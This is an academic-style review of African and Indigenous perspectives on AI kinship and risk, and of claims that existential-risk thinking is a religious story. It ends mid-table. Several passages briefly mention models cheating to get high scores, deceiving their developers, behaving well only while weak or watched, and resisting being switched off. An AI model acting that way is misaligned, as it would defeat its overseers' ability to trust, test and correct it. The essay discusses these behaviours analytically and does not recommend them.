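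## Arguments from African and Indigenous thought

Song's claim that people have always lived with beings more capable than themselves doesn't settle what they would owe a new one. Several Indigenous writers in North America and the Pacific suggest treating it as a relative. Some African philosophers also think about minds in terms of relationships. Writers from both groups object that, for colonised peoples, the world has already ended.

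"African" and "Indigenous" each cover many peoples who disagree among themselves. CASTAC (2026), a blog by anthropologists who study technology, quotes a warning that dividing the world into African and Western, or human and non-human, repeats the thinking behind colonial conquest. The warning also applies to contrasting a gentle Indigenous view of AI with a fearful Western one.

### Machines in the circle of kin

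*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) responds to a manifesto in which Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, praised guidelines for designing AI around human well-being. Lewis and colleagues reply that this approach still puts humans at the centre. In many Indigenous traditions, a person's relatives include animals, rocks and winds, so people need to work out where increasingly lifelike machines belong among these relatives. Three of the four contributors write about their own people's traditions, and all four say they speak for nobody else.

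Noelani Arista begins with the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, the stillborn son of the sky father. His parents bury him, and the first taro plant grows from his body. Their second son, whom they name after him, lives. Taro is therefore the Hawaiians' elder brother. They tend it and it feeds them, and they still avoid arguing when poi, a paste made from taro, is on the table. Arista proposes calling AI *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the word for land, because people should treat AI as they treat whatever nourishes them. The test of the relationship is *pono*, a balance that shows in the health of land and people together. Arista thinks current AI fails this test because people imagine it as a slave that adds to its developers' power and wealth.

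Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, writes about *wahkohtowin*, a kinship that extends beyond the family. The Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate in ways an English speaker wouldn't expect. A record player is animate but a radio is not, and some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Both animate and inanimate things have a place in the circle of kinship. In early 2018 Pechawis suggested to a dinner party of mostly Native friends that AIs might have a place there too. Most of the guests opposed the idea, some vehemently, and one later wrote that AI was already an exploitative, capitalist technology.

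The Cree language keeper Keith Goulet was more open. He immediately discussed how one would address such a relative (*nisîmis* for a younger AI, as for a younger brother or sister). He said he would accept one, with the proviso that he would treat a baby giraffe and his baby grandchild differently. He also thought that many Cree people would refuse. The essay's only evidence of what other Indigenous people think of the idea comes from one dinner party and one phone call. This evidence is limited, but most of it goes against the proposal.

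Suzanne Kite's contribution draws on Lakota thought about where minds come from. In this view, spirits come from the stars, humans cannot create them, and no being can give itself one. Engineers could build a machine, but any spirit it had would have come from elsewhere. Kite's grandfather speaks of stones as ancestors who know things and want to help. Computers contain minerals from the ground, so a relationship with AI includes a relationship with the mines that supply them. The Lakota also have a ceremony for making relatives, the *huŋká*, which joins two people and obliges them to be generous. Anyone who wants the ceremony is expected to consider first whether he can provide the feasts, and then to give away everything he owns.

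| Contribution | What people would owe the machine | What the machine would owe people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawaiian (Arista) | The care they give to land that feeds them | Nourishment, as taro gives |
| Cree (Pechawis) | A kin term, their language and perhaps a place in ceremonies | Respect for the culture it joins, by implication |
| Lakota (Kite) | Respect for it and for everything it came from, including stone | Reciprocity, though Kite doesn't say in what form |

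People's side of the bargain is much clearer than the machine's, because the essay is mainly about how people should behave.

A larger group took up these ideas. Davidson (2020), writing for the Canadian research institute CIFAR, describes 20 months of discussion and two workshops with people from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. These led to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper* (2020). The paper has no single position, and the group presents it as a collection that ranges from design guidelines to poetry. According to P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design*, the guidelines are for any group that wants to develop AI ethically, meaning in line with Indigenous perspectives. Under them, developers should start from a particular community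 and make their systems accountable to it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, works this way. It built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers donated, and it keeps control of the data.

The guidelines address whose intentions a system should follow, a question that alignment research often leaves open, but they don't make a system follow those intentions. Lewis and colleagues never claim that kinship would make a powerful machine harmless, although Younas's argument that Indigenous cosmologies are a reason for less anxiety depends on something like that claim.

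Pechawis fears extremely powerful beings that work for governments and corporations, act on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous people, and are even less accountable to the public than their creators. He writes that he isn't worried about AI "going Skynet", a reference to the network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, but he gives no reason to expect the beings he fears to stay under their employers' control.

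### The ogbanje

In the Igbo tradition of Nigeria, an ogbanje is a spirit child who dies young and returns to the same mother to be born again. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, writes about the ogbanje in a chapter of *Imagining AI*. She treats AI as a set of ideas about beings that cross the boundaries of the human, and shows that Igbo and Yoruba traditions had such ideas independently of Western science fiction.

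Chinua Achebe's novel *Things Fall Apart* (1958) contains the best-known example. Ekwefi has lost nine of her ten children. After one of the deaths, a medicine man slashes the child's body with a razor and drags it to the Evil Forest to discourage the spirit from coming back. The tenth child, Ezinma, survives but is often ill. The medicine man gets her to show him where she has buried her *iyi-uwa*, the object that ties an ogbanje to the spirit world. He digs up a smooth pebble wrapped in a rag, and her family believes she will now stay.

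Ezinma's parents adore her, but they don't trust the spirit they think is in her. They look for a hidden allegiance that her behaviour can't confirm or rule out, much as some AI researchers search inside a model for goals that don't show in its answers. The parents' search is easier because the allegiance is tied to a single object, and the child can lead them to it.

Doctors have suggested that many supposed ogbanje had sickle-cell disease, which is common in Nigeria and can kill several children in one family. If so, parents saw purpose in an inherited disorder, and people could misread a faulty machine in the same way. An ogbanje threatens nobody outside the family, so the story has no bearing on whether a non-human mind could endanger humanity.

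### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summed up in the proverb "a person is a person through other persons." On this view, one becomes a full person by living well with others in a community. This raises the questions of whether a machine could ever belong to such a community and how machines will affect its members.

Philosophers who start from relationships disagree about the first question. Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, bases moral standing on a being's capacity for communal relationships, in which people share a way of life and care for each other's good. On this view, a machine that could neither care about people nor benefit from their care would have no moral standing. The Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane has used the Ubuntu proverb to criticise Descartes's picture of the mind as an isolated thinker. In 2020 she and Jelle van Dijk argued that robots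 are not the kind of being to which people could grant or deny rights. Relational thinking, like Confucianism, can therefore lead to different attitudes to AI, since it led Kite to include machines in the circle of relationships and Birhane to exclude them.

On the second question, Segun argues in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* that the drive to put AI into every part of life endangers values that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics prize. The Ubuntu proverb offers a possible reason. If people become persons through one another, a machine that replaces a friend or a carer takes away part of what makes them persons. Zhao has a similar worry about alienation, and both worries apply even if the machine obeys people.

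Metz also argues that AI should not maximise total well-being, because it would then override people's dignity and their special duties to their families. He is arguing against utilitarianism, but he shares Bostrom's distrust of machines that, like the imagined paperclip-maker, pursue a single quantity without limit.

Ubuntu also gives people a reason to care about extinction. Nyamudo (2026), in *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, uses it to defend the worth of people not yet born and to work out what the state and even the poor owe them. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, write that human extinction would violate the care for future generations found in the traditions of many ethnic communities in the Global South. In a well-known argument on the other side, the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti claimed in 1969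 that time in traditional African thought has a long past and almost no future, though later African philosophers have disputed this. Mbiti also described the recently dead as members of the community for as long as somebody remembers them. On that view, extinction would destroy them as well, a loss that Bostrom doesn't count.

### The windigo

Ojibwe, Cree and other Algonquian-speaking peoples of North America tell of the windigo, a cannibal that hunts people in the hungry months of winter. It grows with every meal, and its hunger grows with it, so it can never be full. Many windigos were once humans who ate human flesh in a famine or were merely greedy. One purpose of the stories was to teach people to share food when it was scarce.

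The Ojibwe writer Basil Johnston suggests in *The Manitous* (1995) that windigos survived by turning into corporations, which devour forests as the old ones devoured people. In *Braiding Sweetgrass* (2013), the Potawatomi botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer compares the windigo to a positive feedback loop, in which each increase causes a further increase.

The paperclip factory has such a loop too, because each resource it takes helps it take more. But in the standard argument, it keeps taking resources because its goal was badly chosen, and its owners may be decent people. In a windigo story, the appetite starts as a human vice. In Johnston's terms, a company that would risk everyone's life for a larger share of the paperclip market was a windigo before it built the machine. The two explanations are compatible, since greed can make a company hurry, which makes it more likely to choose the wrong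 goal.

The windigo is therefore a counterexample to the idea that Indigenous stories portray powerful beings only as kin. The older stories are about the ruin of a family or a camp, and Johnston and Kimmerer extend the destruction to forests and the climate, but none of these versions is about human extinction.

People also acted on the belief. In 1907 the Canadian police arrested Jack Fiddler, a leader of the Sucker clan in northern Ontario, for helping to kill a sick woman who his people believed was turning into a windigo. He was said to have killed fourteen windigos. The anthropologist Lou Marano argued in 1982 that most of the accused were sick people whom a starving camp could not support. If he is right, fear of the windigo gave people a reason to kill the weakest members of their camp.

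### Whose world ends

Decolonial critics, who study how colonial power persists after formal colonies end, say that talk of human extinction also does harm. Their first objection is that some colonised peoples have already lived through catastrophe. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argues, in essays on climate change, that the Anishinaabe (a group of peoples that includes the Ojibwe and Potawatomi) already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia. The Anishinaabe have lost most of their land, and with it many of the plants and animals their way of life depended on. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay from the climate justice movement, describes today's global civilisation as built on the ashes of others.

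The scale of the loss supports these arguments. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million Indigenous people in the Americas, roughly nine in ten, had died by 1600, mostly of disease. Even a loss this large does not meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, apply the objection to popular books on human extinction and global catastrophic risk. They argue that these books serve to secure "white futures" more than the future in general, and contrast them with the futures that Black and Indigenous writers imagine. A writer with such a motive would probably judge poorly which losses count as catastrophes and which precautions are fair, though the danger could still be real.

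Colonised peoples have also had their own apocalyptic religious movements. In 1890 many Lakota took up the Ghost Dance, which promised the return of the dead and the buffalo and an earth without white settlers. The US Army killed more than 200 Lakota at Wounded Knee that December. *Apocalypse from Below* reports that some political theorists now defend apocalyptic politics against critics such as Mitchell and Chaudhury, who associate it with authoritarian responses to the climate crisis.

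The second objection is that talk of a future threat to "humanity" hides who is suffering now and who makes the decisions. In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", Birhane argues that technology companies now seek the kind of control over African societies that colonial powers once took by force. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map Africa's population from satellite images, which the company presented as help for aid agencies. Birhane points out that Facebook made itself an authority on where Africans live by doing this. Piotrowska (2026), in *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy*, fears that education built on supposedly neutral AI will leave no room for the histories of most of the world's people. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reads a speech by the UN Secretary-General as assuming that countries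 already agree on what safety is, and she questions that assumption.

Defenders of the existential-risk view reply that human extinction differs in kind from the destruction of a people, because nobody would be left to revive a language or reclaim land. Whyte can describe his ancestors' dystopia because they had descendants. Arista could spend two years posting a Hawaiian word a day on Facebook, with songs and proverbs to explain its meaning, because the language had survived.

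Some peoples, however, have left no survivors, and for them the loss was as complete as extinction would be. A critic who rejects the standpoint of humankind as a whole can therefore deny that extinction differs in kind from the destruction of a people. But extinction would destroy every people, including those that have survived earlier attempts to destroy them, so a person who cared only about the Lakota would have as much reason to fear it as Bostrom has.

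An existential catastrophe caused by AI would also affect the people with the least say in how AI is developed. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues call mass death particularly unjust when it happens in the Global South because of technology that the Global North develops and mainly profits from. The decolonial question of who decides is therefore at least as urgent for existential risk as it is for Facebook's map.

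The remaining disagreement is about priorities. The harms that Birhane describes are already happening, while extinction is a risk of unknown probability. Outside evaluators and mandatory incident reports could help with both. But a pause in training the largest models would do little for the Kenyan workers who, as *Time* reported in 2023, earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI's systems.

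### African research on catastrophic risk

Some African researchers work on catastrophic AI risk full time. The ILINA Program is an AI governance organisation based in Kenya, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the program asks for money to pay each fellow $12,000 and says it wants to help talented Africans into work on existential risk from AI. One topic in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* is how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about that risk.

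ILINA's researchers have changed the argument considerably, although a critic could say that they are importing the story, because ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is also affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, however, lists traditional African thought on the long-term future among his research subjects. The 2024 paper by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues discusses six dangers, and mass death from misaligned AI comes last, after economic decline, armed conflict, lasting dictatorship, manipulation and the subordination of cultures. They argue that the main methods of alignment add to this subordination, because the people who rate a model's answers or write its principles bring their own culture's values. One study they cite links this kind of training to much more secular answers from OpenAI's models.

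They also explain why countries that don't build such systems should act early. Their governments could not easily block software that people can reach through a private network, and the data centres running it may be abroad. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, had already asked what influence these countries could have.

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) object to how AI companies measure disaster. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a loss far below that sum could ruin a small economy. Ireri and colleagues propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, which would be $5 billion for a country with a GDP of $100 billion.

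They also conclude that misalignment itself could not take a distinctively African form. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and use much the same designs. The data differ, since African languages and values are not Western ones, but Ireri and colleagues regard all human data as samples of one range of human behaviour. Unfamiliar conditions can therefore expose a fault in a model without creating a new kind of fault. A model that exploits a badly chosen measure will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London".

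The step about data is the weakest, because it assumes that people's needs and motives are much the same everywhere, which many anthropologists would dispute. The rest is convincing. Culture can influence who gets hurt, what counts as a disaster and which faults testers notice, but the training process can go wrong in the same way anywhere.

### If the machine does not reciprocate

Lewis and colleagues quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who divides respect for other forms of life into two attitudes. One is the self-discipline to act responsibly towards other beings. The other is a willingness to seek covenants with them "on a mutually agreeable basis". Self-discipline does not depend on getting anything in return, so if people built a machine that gave nothing back, they would still have to answer for it and for the mining it required. But such a machine would not be kin in the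 full sense, because a covenant needs both parties to agree.

A person considers whether he can meet the obligations of the *huŋká* before he asks for the ceremony. A developer who followed the same rule would find out whether a machine could meet its obligations in a relationship before giving it power over people. This is close to Christiano's advice to slow down, but it doesn't depend on a forecast of catastrophe.

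Kinship doesn't rule out force, either. Ezinma's parents let the medicine man dig for the pebble, and Fiddler's people killed members of their own community. But the child and the sick woman were weaker than the people around them, so neither story shows what to do about a relative who can outwit the whole family. That family would depend on the relative's goodwill, which alignment research tries to secure.

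Goodwill is also easy to imitate in words, especially for a system rewarded in training for pleasing answers. The *huŋká* requires more than words, since a person who gives away all his possessions makes a real sacrifice. A machine's nearest equivalent might be to hand back resources it could have kept, or to accept being switched off when it could have prevented it. Researchers can test for both, but a machine that behaved well only while it was weak would pass, just as Solomon's jinn kept working while they thought he was watching.

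## Is the existential-risk view itself a religious story?

Some critics place the existential-risk view within a religious tradition. They argue that people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it are both retelling the Jewish and Christian story of the end of the world with a machine in God's place, mostly without noticing. Both groups' views do resemble that story, but the resemblance is much closer for those who long for superintelligence.

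### Geraci on Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argues that researchers in robotics and AI took over a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian texts, such as 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation, and combined it with the technologies of science fiction. He calls the result "Apocalyptic AI". Jews and Christians wrote these texts between the second century BC and the first century AD, under Greek and then Roman rule. They thought that evil was winning and that God would soon replace the world with a better one.

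Robert Geraci's 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* lists four features of apocalyptic thinking: a divided world, a sense of alienation, a new world that ends the division, and purified bodies for the people who will live there. His main examples are popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

In the ancient texts, the division between good and evil separates heaven from earth and saints from sinners. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the division is between the slow, mortal body and the mind, which they regard as a pattern of information that a machine could run faster and for much longer.

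Alienation comes from living on the losing side, as when the faithful in 1 Enoch complain, "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail." Geraci points out that death is the most visible sign that evil rules. Moravec and Kurzweil don't live under a foreign empire, but they do resent death, which destroys nearly everything a person has learned. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope that an AI can one day use them to recreate him.

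Moravec and Kurzweil both expect a new world. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec describes machines that inherit the Earth from humans and spread into space. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity, when machine intelligence will transform human life beyond recognition, will come in 2045, and he expects intelligence eventually to fill the universe. Both rely on evolution rather than God to guarantee this future, because they think each stage of progress leads to a faster one.

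The new bodies are the most striking match. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in a machine. According to Geraci, most apocalyptic believers objected only to the bodies of sinful humanity and looked forward to better ones. Moravec's patient, who gets a new body, fits that hope better than a soul that leaves its body for good.

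Moravec's and Kurzweil's views therefore have all four features, but it is less certain that these features came from Christianity. People who have never read Revelation also want to avoid death, and the Daoist contributor to Song's book draws a similar hope from another religion, welcoming AI as a new class of immortals, the "Digital Celestials".

### Hope, despair and the AI prophets

The believers Geraci describes expect a happy ending, but the anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both hopeful and despairing forms of AI apocalypticism. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes her remark that "religious language runs wild" among the largely secular people who talk about AI's future.

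At a small conference at a British university, Singler found hope among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing, suffering and death. One speaker called on the audience to phase out suffering by redesigning human moods from birth, and others talked of leaving Earth in new bodies. When Singler suggested that the supreme good they sought sounded rather like God, they strongly denied it.

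Her example of despair comes from LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to ending suffering would want to have existed sooner, and so might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped build it, by simulating them in endless torment after their deaths. Yudkowsky banned the subject and said the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage". Members compared the idea to the hell they had heard about in Sunday school and to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible penalty for unbelief is infinite.

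Roko's Basilisk is probably the most religious idea in the AI debate, because it has a judge, a resurrection and a hell. But the standard argument for existential risk doesn't depend on it. The paperclip-making AI in that argument kills people whether they helped to build it or opposed it.

Lagerkvist and colleagues (a media scholar, a biblical scholar and a philosopher) compare public figures such as Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. They use the term "prophetic memory" for habits of speech and conduct that people take from the Bible and repeat without realising it. Harari warns that AI could put out the light of consciousness and leave the universe in darkness, which reminds them of Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens and saw that "they had no light". They argue that the role of prophet also brings power and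 money, because someone who foretells both disaster and rescue looks like the person to trust with the rescue, and because alarming stories about AI seem to attract more investment in it.

The parallel between Harari and Jeremiah is good, but others are much weaker. Lagerkvist and colleagues treat Altman's "we'll see in the coming years" as an echo of the prophet as seer. They admit that the phrase is commonplace but argue that his authority makes it prophetic. They also note that Harari denies being a prophet, and answer that the prophet Amos denied it too. If both making predictions and refusing the title count as prophetic, anyone who talks about the future can be called a prophet. Their sample has the same weakness, because they searched for texts that combined AI with apocalypse and chose those that showed the rhetoric they wanted to study. They acknowledge that it isn't comprehensive,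 so it can't show how common this rhetoric is.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more historical argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe it as a map of the ideologies behind talk of existential risk. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

| Movement | Main idea |
| --- | --- |
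| Transhumanism | Technology should free people from ageing, suffering and other human limits |
| Extropianism | An early, libertarian form of transhumanism that favours unlimited growth |
| Singularitarianism | The Singularity is coming, and people should work to make it a good one |
| Cosmism | Humans and their machines should spread through the cosmos |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, as LessWrong's members try to do |
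| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a very important moral task |

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia, and that they drive the race to build human-level AI. They also trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In their view, the promise of paradise and the warning of extinction belong to the same ideology.

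Much of this history is accurate. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, four years before his paper on existential risk. That paper includes a category of existential risk, the "crunch", in which human life goes on but humanity never develops into something posthuman. Most people would not call that a catastrophe, and a reader who isn't a transhumanist has good reason to leave the category out. Yudkowsky also began as an enthusiast. In 2000 he helped start an institute (later MIRI) to bring about superintelligence sooner.

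The bundle is less useful for explaining the present dispute because it groups opponents together. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen wants developers to go faster, and Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find that his 2023 manifesto treats concern about existential risk as harmful. Bareis and colleagues themselves credit Andreessen's political connections with helping to bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, although he is one of its best-known opponents. The bundle also doesn't account well for Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in ordinary machine-learning research and took up the warnings late.

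### Apocalypse and extinction

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan agrees that religious echoes are everywhere, but he also gives the best reply to the charge that the existential-risk view is itself religious. He distinguishes apocalypse, which secures "a sense of an ending", from extinction, which brings "only the ending of sense". An apocalypse finally brings justice: the wicked lose, the good win, and history turns out to have had a point. After an extinction, no one remains to judge anything, and the physical universe carries on regardless.

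He dates the second idea to modern times. Earlier Europeans could easily imagine God ending the world, but imagining extinction required giving up the belief that a creator keeps the universe full of life. Evidence helped weaken that belief in 1796, when the naturalist Georges Cuvier argued that mammoth bones belonged to a species unlike any living elephant, and that a whole kind of animal could therefore disappear for good.

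With this distinction, we can compare Geraci's features with the scenario described by people who warn of extinction. Two features, a new world and new bodies, are missing from it. Alienation fits poorly, because Yudkowsky assumes that ordinary life is worth keeping when he writes that everyone will die, including children who "did not do anything wrong". The divided world fits in part. MIRI presents humanity with a stark choice between halting development and losing everything, but this is a choice between two outcomes and involves no evil power. Geraci says that Hollywood films in which the world simply ends are "eschatological" and not truly apocalyptic, and Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge in a note that his definition is about rebirth, unlike the recent talk of doom.

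The check gives a less clear result for individuals, because many of them have both hopes and fears. Bostrom thinks that a well-aligned superintelligence could end disease and ageing, and that future includes both the new world and the new bodies. But he doesn't offer the guarantee that Revelation gives its readers, because his good future depends on engineering that people may get wrong.

People who warn of extinction have more in common with the older biblical prophets. Geraci points out that the prophecies in Isaiah came centuries before the true apocalypses and were hopes and warnings about actual politics. Such warnings were often conditional. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, but they repent and God spares them. Lagerkvist and colleagues write that the true AI prophets will be known only once their predictions come true. By that standard Jonah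 was a false prophet, because his warning worked. Jonah was furious that God spared the city, but most people who warn about AI would be delighted if their warnings prevented the disaster they predict.

Moynihan thinks the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have the closest religious ancestors. Some accelerationists say they would welcome AI replacing humanity. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that perfecting intelligence would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". In the Middle Ages, the Brethren of the Free Spirit believed they could become divine by casting off moral rules, which Moynihan compares to the accelerationists' dislike of regulation.

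Moynihan also finds religious echoes among those who are cautious about AI. Medieval theologians, first in the Ashʿarite school of Islam and later among Franciscans such as William of Ockham, asked what God could do if nothing limited his power. They distinguished the orderly way God actually behaves from everything he could do. Moynihan likens this to the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. Part of the intellectual history he describes is Muslim, which counts against the view that only the West could have imagined such a mind.

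### Whether a religious origin discredits a belief

Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws a practical conclusion from the resemblance. Thelot finds six stages in most stories of a catastrophe that leads to paradise, and finds the same six in talk of superintelligence. The similarities, Thelot concludes, make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. Climate change shows what is wrong with this inference:

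| Stage | Superintelligence, according to Thelot | Climate change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A corrupt present | Imperfect bodies and minds | A polluted planet |
| A prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | Scientists warn of dangerous warming |
| A time of trial | Lost jobs and social upheaval | Fires, floods and failed harvests |
| A threat to survival | Misaligned superintelligence | Warming that feeds on itself |
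| A rescue | Researchers solve alignment | Clean energy becomes cheap |
| A perfect world | Abundance, and endless digital life | A clean and fairer economy |

The climate column is about as good a match as the superintelligence column. Opponents of climate policy do call climate scientists fanatics, as Moynihan notes, but the planet is still warming. Thelot illustrates the rescue stage with scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment, though asteroids have hit the Earth and nobody thinks that tracking them is a symptom of repressed anxiety. The superintelligence column also combines the views of different people. The prophecy and the perfect world come mostly from Kurzweil's side, and the threat to survival from Yudkowsky's.

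To discredit the warnings, a critic has to show that people would give them whether or not the danger were real. Probability theory makes clear how much that would achieve:

odds after hearing the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is an existential danger, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that many experts are warning of one. If experts are four times as likely to give such warnings when the danger is real, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If they are equally likely to give them either way, the estimate stays at 5%. A completely successful debunking of the experts' fear would therefore remove it as evidence of danger, but it wouldn't show that people are safe.

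It also affects only evidence that rests on experts' word, such as surveys of their estimates. A reader who has checked the premises, or seen an experiment in which a model deceives its developers, has other grounds for the belief, which a critic would have to challenge separately.

Several kinds of evidence could show whether inherited stories are producing the fear:

- **Whether people change their minds when machines change.** In 2023 Hinton said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, after decades of building it. Lagerkvist and colleagues describe this in the language of prophetic calling, but it is also what a person who responds to evidence would do.
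- **Whether a religious upbringing makes a difference.** In a 2016 survey of LessWrong members, about 84% held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without religion. If leftover religious expectations cause the fear, members from religious families should fear AI more than the rest.
- **What happens when a date passes.** The American preacher William Miller predicted the return of Christ by 1844, and some of his followers, instead of giving up the prophecy, decided that it had come true invisibly in heaven. Yudkowsky told *The Guardian* in 2024 that the time left was more like five years than fifty, though it could be two or ten. If AI grows far more capable by the late 2030s, nothing terrible happens and he only moves the date, his critics will have a strong case.
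- **Whether the same people see an apocalypse in everything.** The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. A general taste for doom wouldn't explain that gap. A critic could answer that religious stories favour an enemy with a mind over a gas, which is a fair suspicion, but Ord's reasons for the gap are in print and open to challenge.

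Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, all of them wrong so far. The list is good evidence against working out dates from scripture, but poor evidence about extinction in general, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction to it.

Philosophers had a similar dispute about the idea of progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that progress was only a secular version of Christian eschatology, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied that people began to believe in progress because the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive, which left them to make their own history. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer about where history was going, he argued, so they stretched a sensible idea about accumulating knowledge until it seemed to provide one.

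Moynihan thinks existential risk may be another sound idea that people stretch too far, and he admits to stretching it himself at the end of his 2020 book on human extinction. The claim that AI could kill everyone does not require this stretching, but it looks to him like a leftover religious hope for the millennium when people claim that an aligned superintelligence will settle every moral question for good, so that they can lock in the answers and spread them across the universe. Unlike Thelot, he says the risks "are very real", and he treats the religious echoes as a reason to watch for distortion.

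### The argument without its imagery

Most of the standard argument for existential risk from AI needs no imagery. Christiano's version doesn't use the paperclip example, and researchers can test its claim that models cheat to get high scores. The result doesn't depend on the researchers' religious upbringing.

The step from a very capable machine to one that nobody can stop relies more on imagery. If a writer says only that a superintelligence would find a way, the reader may be substituting the idea of an all-powerful God for the missing explanation. A better writer would explain how the machine gets chips, electricity and human help, how long each takes and who might notice. The priority some longtermists give to preventing extinction also relies on viewing the whole future from no particular standpoint, which Moynihan compares to the viewpoint of the God who judges everyone. But someone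 who cares only about people now alive could also give preventing extinction high priority, since there are more than eight billion of them.

Bareis and colleagues looked for this sort of gap in the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work, found 233 items on AI and existential risk, and cut these to 81 after removing duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found that:

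- many papers measure AI by its performance in contests with humans, and slide from success at one task to general intelligence;
- a considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state, and some simply assume that more computing power will produce it;
- calculations of when disaster will come, and how likely it is, are very common, and lend guesses an air of precision;
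- almost none discuss the money, chips, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on.

The last of these is the most damaging because it concerns the step where imagery can replace argument. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that hardware limits and falling research productivity make an intelligence explosion unlikely. More recent work does better, and the joint warning of September 2026 discusses scarce computing power. The finding about consciousness counts only against the papers that rely on consciousness, since the standard argument doesn't.

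Some papers in the review come close to Geraci's pattern. One proposes building humanoid robots as "heirs" who would carry on the best of our species after our extinction, so it includes at least the new bodies from that pattern. Bareis and colleagues also find that some papers show an "almost messianic confidence" that machines will match or surpass human minds.

Bareis and colleagues' verdict goes further than their method allows. They say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible, but then call them "wishful worries" that policymakers needn't treat as a priority. Showing that 81 papers argue badly for a danger doesn't show that the danger is implausible. The databases also leave out most of the books, blogs and technical reports that make the case for the danger, as Bareis and colleagues partly acknowledge.

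Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments in a different setting, the Lex Fridman podcast, on which scientists and technology executives talk for hours. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes into conclusions and premises, and human coders checked a sample. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair first parted ways:

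| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

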